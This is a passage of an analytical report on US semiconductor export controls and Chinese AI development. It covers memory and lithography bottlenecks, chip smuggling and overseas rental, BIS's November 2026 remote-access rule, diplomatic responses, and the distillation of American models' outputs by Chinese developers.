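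The more urgent of the two bottlenecks in Chinese production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei is producing this year, about 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM of an older type, 80,000 use newer smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, a version Huawei designed to work with slower memory. The 950PR suits only the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

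The other bottleneck is lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, has to use older ones and expose each layer several times, which is slower and produces more faults. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, while a comparable chip takes about three months at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

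Analysts disagree somewhat about whether chip manufacturing or memory limits Huawei more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Huawei by the end of 2025. Epoch AI agrees that memory is the tighter limit for now but expects this to change. In its model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory. Together, these give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output. By 2028, Chinese memory factories reduce Nvidia's HBM advantage to 11 times, but better Nvidia chips increase its advantage in computing per gigabyte to nine times, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

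These are projections from one model with many assumed inputs, such as how much of its memory the Chinese manufacturer CXMT will sell to Huawei. Huawei does better on other measures, such as memory speed, which matters more for running models. By that measure, its projected output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, compared with Nvidia's current 72, but it does not publish the figures needed to judge how well such a system works in practice. None of this is likely to close a gap of 25 times or more.

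Much of the effect that people attribute to the limits on finished chips therefore comes from the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. If Huawei could freely buy Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines, a ban on Nvidia's processors would mainly have brought Huawei more customers.

### What developers say and do

Executives' statements are weak evidence on either side, because the speakers had audiences to persuade. DeepSeek's chief executive, for example, complained about chip bans, while Tencent's president reassured investors.

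Chinese companies' behaviour is more informative. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. China Telecom has since trained models entirely on Ascend chips, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The large volumes of smuggled and rented chips also suggest that developers cannot get enough good chips at home, since buyers would otherwise have little reason to pay smugglers extra for the legal risk.

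Prices are an uncertain guide to how short of chips Chinese developers are, because they also depend on how efficient a model is and how much profit its maker will give up to win customers. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, both Chinese models. A company desperately short of chips might be expected to charge more, but a low price per token does not show that the company can serve everyone who wants to use its model.

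The most specific account of a delay is a Reuters report from late November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as its predecessor. The release was late, and a person familiar with the matter expected the new American restrictions on overseas data centres to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

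Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It trains its models on rented computers, mostly abroad. A source said the company expected the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all access to those computers. Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. The source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for compute in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

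Reuters' sources were anonymous, and neither company responded to its questions. People close to a company may exaggerate a shortage, for example to win help from Beijing. A source familiar with Z.ai's plans said another cause of GLM-5.5's delay was American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. A different source said these defences had slowed Moonshot too. The rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, the month in which Z.ai had planned to release the model, so it can hardly explain why the company was already behind. Z.ai was still able to release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. Moonshot's 12 months is a forecast of what would happen after a complete cut-off, which has not occurred.

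Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, that defences against distillation hurt Chinese developers sooner because they affect post-training and intermediate releases, while limits on rented compute hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term and China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

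### Effects on open-source AI

If the controls made foreign chips and models harder to rely on, Chinese developers may have turned to software they could copy, alter and run themselves. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They measured forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on, and compared the number per project in the weeks around four American policy events with the number in the week before each event. The events were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

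Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The Chinese increase amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. To check whether Chinese developers had simply become more active overall, the researchers made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models. The largest differences occurred around the events that directly restricted chips, as one would expect if the controls were responsible.

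Still, the study shows an association, and its weakest point is how it identifies a developer's country. Jin and colleagues did not know where developers were, so they classed every fork made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes most of the working day in Europe and India, and the morning in New York. The study would then count a surge of interest in Berlin or Bangalore as a Chinese reaction.

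DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a famous new Chinese model would have led developers to copy AI projects even without the rule. The CHIPS Act and the first export rule came less than nine weeks apart, so their effects are hard to separate. The Chinese government had also been promoting open-source software for years before the controls began. With only four events, one coincidence can change the average considerably.

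Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers' output on saving compute, such as by compressing models, grew relative to American output after the 2022 controls. They counted papers by keyword and compared the totals, not the share of each country's research devoted to the topic. Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, so some of that increase would have happened without a chip shortage.

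If the controls did encourage Chinese open models, the effect reaches beyond China. American and Chinese researchers mention these models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and so do researchers at American companies, though American patents hardly ever refer to them. In that case, the controls would be working against their newest aim, which is to keep the world building on American technology. Counts of forks and mentions measure how widely developers use the models, but they don't show whether more chips would have made the models better.

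### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing the years before and after the controls began helps little. The first general rule came in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so all the intense competition in chatbots has taken place since the controls began.

Comparing China with a country not subject to the controls gives a rough idea of how much other factors matter. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored 139. Being able to buy the best chips was not enough for Mistral to overtake DeepSeek. But Mistral also had far less money and fewer engineers than China's industry as a whole, so the comparison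 cannot show how DeepSeek would have done with the same access to chips.

The controls have also never been fully in force. Chinese companies bought H800s legally for a year and H20s for longer, and they stockpiled memory and TSMC dies before the rules restricted them. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the compute available to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips alone amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The measured lag of four to eight months therefore reflects leaky controls. By the lag formula, a country that lost half its compute would fall about three months further behind.

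The United States tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales during 2025, and China then held up shipments of H200 chips. If 600,000 of them are in Hong Kong, they equal about a fifth of all the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and China has partly chosen the shortage they would relieve.

For these reasons, the effect of the controls could be larger or smaller than the lag. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have caught up or even gone ahead. If they had gone ahead, the controls set them back by more than the months CAISI measured. They might equally have stayed about as far behind, because American companies spend so much more.

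The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may offer a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot's models slip over the next year relative to those of developers that need less foreign compute, reduced access to rented chips would be the most likely reason. However, American companies are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, which will make the cause harder to identify because Moonshot is among the companies they accuse of it.

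## Chips reached through other countries, and US enforcement abroad

If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers get about half of their computing power from chips they smuggle in or rent abroad, the effect of the controls depends heavily on what the United States can enforce outside its borders. Smugglers mostly rely on diversion, in which a buyer imports chips into a third country and someone then sends them on to China. Rented chips stay in the third country, and the Chinese company uses them over the internet. Diversion has broken US law since the controls began, but on the usual reading of the rules, renting did not until November 2026.

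### Diversion through third countries

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse Lui of selling more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, while telling the manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2023 and 2024, when the alleged sales took place, exporters did not need a licence to ship the servers to either country. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers totalling about $7.6 million. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, or about 2% of ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled compute.

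A much larger case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. This appears to be the $2.6 billion plot that led ChinaTalk to raise its smuggling estimate for 2025 by 72,000 H100-equivalents. At $35,000 a chip, $2.6 billion would buy about 74,000 chips, so this case could account for the entire increase. An estimate based on such cases rises as investigators find more of them, and it may still be far too low.

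In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. American officials say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the current administration.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring picked up signs of diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company's premises with Singapore officials. Nvidia stopped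 selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges in their statement. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful".

### Renting chips abroad

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented increasing capacity to Chinese customers since October 2022. Singh cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The share is already 36% by ChinaTalk's median estimates, or a quarter using the low end of its range for rented chips.

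If China lost all its rented compute and could not replace it, the lag formula implies its developers would fall another 1.3 months behind using the Institute for Progress figure, or another two months using ChinaTalk's. These are national averages, and a company that depends on rented machines, like Moonshot, would fall much further behind.

In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American rules bar from China. If DePue is right, the companies either smuggled the chips or rented them. Importing Blackwell chips into China without a licence is illegal, but renting them in Malaysia probably broke no rule at the time.

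Tang and Tran call cloud access the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. It requires no false papers, and the data centre handles maintenance. But Washington can cut off access to a rented chip more easily than to a smuggled one, because a data centre can close a customer's account in a day if its own government or its chip supplier gives it reason to, while a smuggled chip in China works until it wears out.

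### Re-exports, listed companies and their subsidiaries

American export law can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A company in Malaysia that sends an American chip on to China is making a "re-export", and one that passes the chip to another user inside Malaysia is making an "in-country transfer". Either may need a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part. The shipments that prosecutors attribute to Lui needed a licence for this reason, although Malaysia and Singapore were then open destinations. The *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value.

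The Entity List covers buyers instead of items. Some companies have avoided the list by trading through affiliates with other names, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 BIS tried to stop this with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Indirect and combined stakes count, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%.

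BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year in November 2025 after a trade agreement with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again, according to the law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Megaspeed itself is not on the Entity List, and critics have blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for that.

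Chinese companies' subsidiaries still face limits on buying advanced chips while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Since November 2023, the chip rules have included a separate test based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, whether or not the company is on a list. After the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether this test still applied. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

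### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with controlled American technology or equipment. Without it, a company could largely avoid re-export rules by having its chips made entirely outside the United States. In 2023 BIS widened the version for advanced chips to cover sales anywhere in the world "to or for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

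Suppose a Taiwanese company on BIS's list of approved designers develops an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The chip performs 2,000 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 2,000 × 8 = 32,000. That is above 4,800, which places the chip in 3A090.a, and above 21,000, the level at which BIS stops considering sales to China case by case. The EAR apply to the chip because TSMC's factory uses American chipmaking machines, even though the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer.

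| Buyer | Licence needed? | BIS's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| German company, for its own use in Germany | No | |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 | Presumption of denial |
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Case by case |
| Malaysian subsidiary of an American company | No, if the supplier reports the sale | |
| German data centre renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Case by case |

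A chip covered by the rule stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server (The National Law Review, 2026), including a server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico.

### The remote-access rule

The last three rows of the table reflect BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre in any foreign country that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, elsewhere in Group D:5 or in Macau.

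The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 214 B300s, at roughly 56,000 each. The law firm WilmerHale calls this limit notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much TPP in a small order without a licence.

Training DeepSeek-V3 within the limit, on 758 H800s, would take about five months. Pretraining V4-Pro, which needed about three times as many operations, would take around 14 months. A Chinese start-up could still develop a model of late-2024 size on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, but not at the pace of recent releases.

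A provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are separate sites networked to share work and data as one system. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying it with models.

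The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for American-run data centres abroad. The *de minimis* exemption does not apply either.

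"Knowledge" in this rule includes what an exporter should have found out. The exporter must get information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use until it resolves the doubt.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. An exporter needs no licence if a data centre's Chinese customers use its chips only for such systems and the exporter reports this to BIS. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exception's limits will be hard to enforce because the same chips can both rank videos and train language models, and an exporter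 would have to rely on the data centre's operator to say how customers use them.

#### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. If Lui's alleged shipments took place today, the servers would need a licence before they reached Kuala Lumpur.

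Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the chips, their TPP and the quantity. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia while local competitors wait for permission. A company whose ultimate parent is in China does not qualify, but one that a Chinese individual owns and runs from California might, because the exemption depends on where the headquarters is. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based, Chinese-owned companies had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

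The United Arab Emirates has needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, but in July 2026 BIS published a separate rule giving it more favourable treatment. The November rule still requires licences for the country but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies, and applications for other transactions start from a presumption of approval. A company in Singapore that is not American-owned thus faces a stricter review than one in Abu Dhabi, although Singapore officials had helped to inspect Megaspeed.

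#### The February deadline

Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. A&O Shearman adds that the rule does not define "significant volume" here, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. The penalty seems to concern future purchases, so it may deter operators that already have all the chips they want less than those that plan to expand.

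The rule also requires contract factories to get a licence before supplying certain AI chips to any designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, even if the chips never go to China. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot obtain authorised status under the new terms, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS maintains that part of this was already the law. Since November 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, BIS asserts that this requirement has always applied if the Chinese company receives the chips itself, is the real purchaser, or remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

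On this reading, an exporter shipping 10,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre in 2024 needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to rent 6,000 of them, but not if it was going to rent only 4,000. Under the new section 744.24, the exporter would need a licence if the company was going to rent more than 758.

The wording of the 2023 rules gives BIS some support. They covered chips going "to or for" Chinese companies, and "for" would add little if it meant only the companies that took delivery. BIS can also argue that its earlier advice doesn't apply, because that advice dealt with selling computing time as a service. An exporter that ships chips is still shipping goods, even if it does so because a Chinese customer has arranged to use most of them.

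That earlier advice is nevertheless the best evidence against BIS. In 2009 BIS published an opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026 American controls did not stop data centres from giving Chinese companies remote access. Companies had relied on the advice for years, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's new account of past deployments "contestable".

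BIS's support for new legislation makes its position harder to defend. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It has not become law, and will lapse unless it does so before this Congress ends in January. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the bill that the agency thought it lacked this power, and doubts that existing law authorises every part of the new rule.

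This objection is stronger against section 744.24 than against BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. The 2023 requirement applies when someone ships a chip, while section 744.24 can apply when a new customer logs in to a chip that stays in the same rack under the same owner. BIS responds that the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. A court would have to decide whether renting out computing time is such a change or a service that Congress has not yet made subject to export controls.

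Until then, a company that served Chinese customers in 2024 must decide whether to admit breaking a rule that its lawyers may have told it did not exist. The 50% test limits how many companies face this choice. It probably covers data centres built around one large Chinese customer but not general cloud providers.

### Checking who uses the chips

The usual objection to rules like these is that BIS has too few inspectors. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports more than 70 data centres in Singapore alone. Inspectors who visited them could count the chips but could not tell from the racks whose model the chips were training. Prosecutors are also slow. The shipments in the Lui case allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026, after Nvidia had released much better chips.

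The November rule partly addresses this by making exporters and data centres do the checking. A large server maker with American customers has good reason to ask questions, since a violation could cost it far more than one sale. The checks work less well when a buyer lies. Prosecutors allege that manufacturers received false documents in the Lui case, and a dishonest data centre could also supply a false customer list. The monthly reports may help by giving BIS a record to compare with what it finds on site.

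Another proposal is to have chips prove where they are. In Congress, the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of location verification. One method depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if t is the round-trip time in milliseconds,

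distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so only a quick reply is good evidence of its location.

Such checks would help against diversion, as long as nobody can extract the key, and would help BIS decide which sites to inspect first. They would not address rented compute, since a chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location while a company in Beijing used it. They might also make foreign buyers more suspicious of American chips, which would work against the aim of keeping the world on American technology.

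Even with perfect compliance, Chinese companies can legally rent up to 12 million TPP from a data centre abroad and, according to The Straits Times, lease data centres in the United States. A chip installed in Texas is never exported, so export rules do not cover it. Tang and Tran describe the Remote Access Security Act as an attempt to extend export-control law to some foreign use of computers in the United States. For now, American providers may serve Chinese customers from data centres in the United States in amounts that would require a licence in Malaysia.

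### How other governments have responded

Singapore replied on 16 November that it was a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law. It said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Two days later, Malaysia announced that its data centres must comply with the US rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

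Neither reply is defiant, but the burden falls mostly on these countries. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* cites an estimate by DBS, a Singapore bank, that the five countries have 7 to 9% of the world's data-centre capacity. American companies account for only about 30% of the power that Malaysian data centres have contracted for, so many of the other projects may need licences. An analyst at Macquarie expects "a slowdown, not a halt". Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that new projects could be delayed by months, and that lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

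Resentment matters because the United States needs these governments' help. American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor on their own authority. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf, a former Commerce official in charge of export controls, says that allies will adopt controls like Washington's only if they believe their own security requires it, and that many also need new legal powers and more staff. In December 2024 the United States rewarded cooperation by exempting countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls on chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The November 2026 rule relies more on threats, including import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

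The Commerce Department did not write the rule, which may not have helped. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Analysts told The Straits Times that the text contains several drafting errors. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could correct the errors.

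Chinese companies may also look for capacity elsewhere, as Moonshot is reported to be doing in Europe. DBS expects investment to move towards places with fewer hurdles. A move to Europe would avoid the licences required for Southeast Asia and Brazil, so a European provider could install new chips sooner. Section 744.24 would still apply, because it covers data centres in every foreign country. To escape American jurisdiction altogether, a provider would need enough chips made without American technology. Huawei is the obvious supplier, but it has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. For the next year or two, moving to Europe would mainly change which officials and companies have to check the customers.

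China can respond more forcefully. It agreed to suspend limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in exchange for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China has also suspended two measures from April 2025. One banned exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, and the other put 11 on an "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and from new investment there. On 9 November 2026 China extended both suspensions for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

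The remote-access rule came out a week later, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing, and analysts warned that Chinese retaliation could damage the truce. Retaliation would also hurt China, because it would give Washington a reason to bring back the Affiliates Rule. Both governments' suspensions expire around 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before data centres serving Chinese companies must have licences. BIS decides those licences case by case, so it could grant more of them to preserve the truce without changing the rule.

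## Training on the outputs of American models

A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without buying, smuggling or renting them, by putting questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers. This technique is known as distillation. American companies also use it, but their terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way. The companies and the US government accuse at least eight Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale, mostly through false accounts. Chip export controls do not cover distillation, because the chips that generate the answers stay in the American company's data centre and only text crosses the border. Whether access to a model could itself count as an export is a separate legal question.

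### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher through its API, the paid connection by which other software uses a model. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and throws out the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer token by token. For one answer the student's error is

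loss = −Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the i-th token the teacher wrote and p(tᵢ) is the probability the student gave it, having seen the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the student gave the teacher's token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 90% it adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the sum smaller, so the student starts to write as the teacher does. It can pick up odd habits on the way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives this as the reason some Chinese models say that they are Claude, Anthropic's model.

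"Distillation" also has an older, narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term comes from a 2015 method in which a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible output. Developers who use a rival's API usually train only on the finished text, so "synthetic data" would be a better name for what they do.

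A Chinese paper from November 2024 shows the procedure on a small scale. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it.

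Developers can also have the teacher model grade answers, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose.

### What the student learns

Distillation mainly passes on skills that a developer would otherwise have to build in post-training, such as step-by-step reasoning or using software tools. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model with about 3 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

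| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Seeing the teacher's reasoning accounted for nearly all the gain on the easy problems, while on the hard ones it added between one and five points to the gain from final answers alone. The starting scores are so close to zero that the untrained model was perhaps also failing to format its answers as expected, in which case part of the gain on GSM8K came from learning the format. A model with hundreds of billions of weights may respond quite differently.

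Distillation does not transfer the teacher model's weights or the broad knowledge it gained in pretraining. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and cannot steal a whole model (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The student model must already be capable before distilled examples are of much use, so its developer needs a large pretraining run of its own.

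Developers also have much work to do after distillation. Lambert estimates that the datasets used at this stage contain around a million prompts, and describes them as the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, similarly describes distilled text as "cold-start data" and credits the big improvements to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

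The stage of training that distillation replaces takes little computation. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create example answers for R1, out of 147,000 for the whole reasoning stage. Distillation saves more in research, because a teacher's answers contain the results of many experiments that the student's developer never had to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with little compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with a lot, which makes other companies' results more valuable to them.

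A model trained on another model's outputs may not learn to refuse the same requests. Someone who trains a model on Claude's programming answers has no reason to include the cases in which Claude declined to help with a weapon. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects.

### How much text is involved

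The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The company attributes the exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply, to five Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
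| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, all five companies together would have collected about 190 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, roughly 170 times as many. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is quite possible for long programming sessions, the total would be about 6% of V4-Pro's pretraining text.

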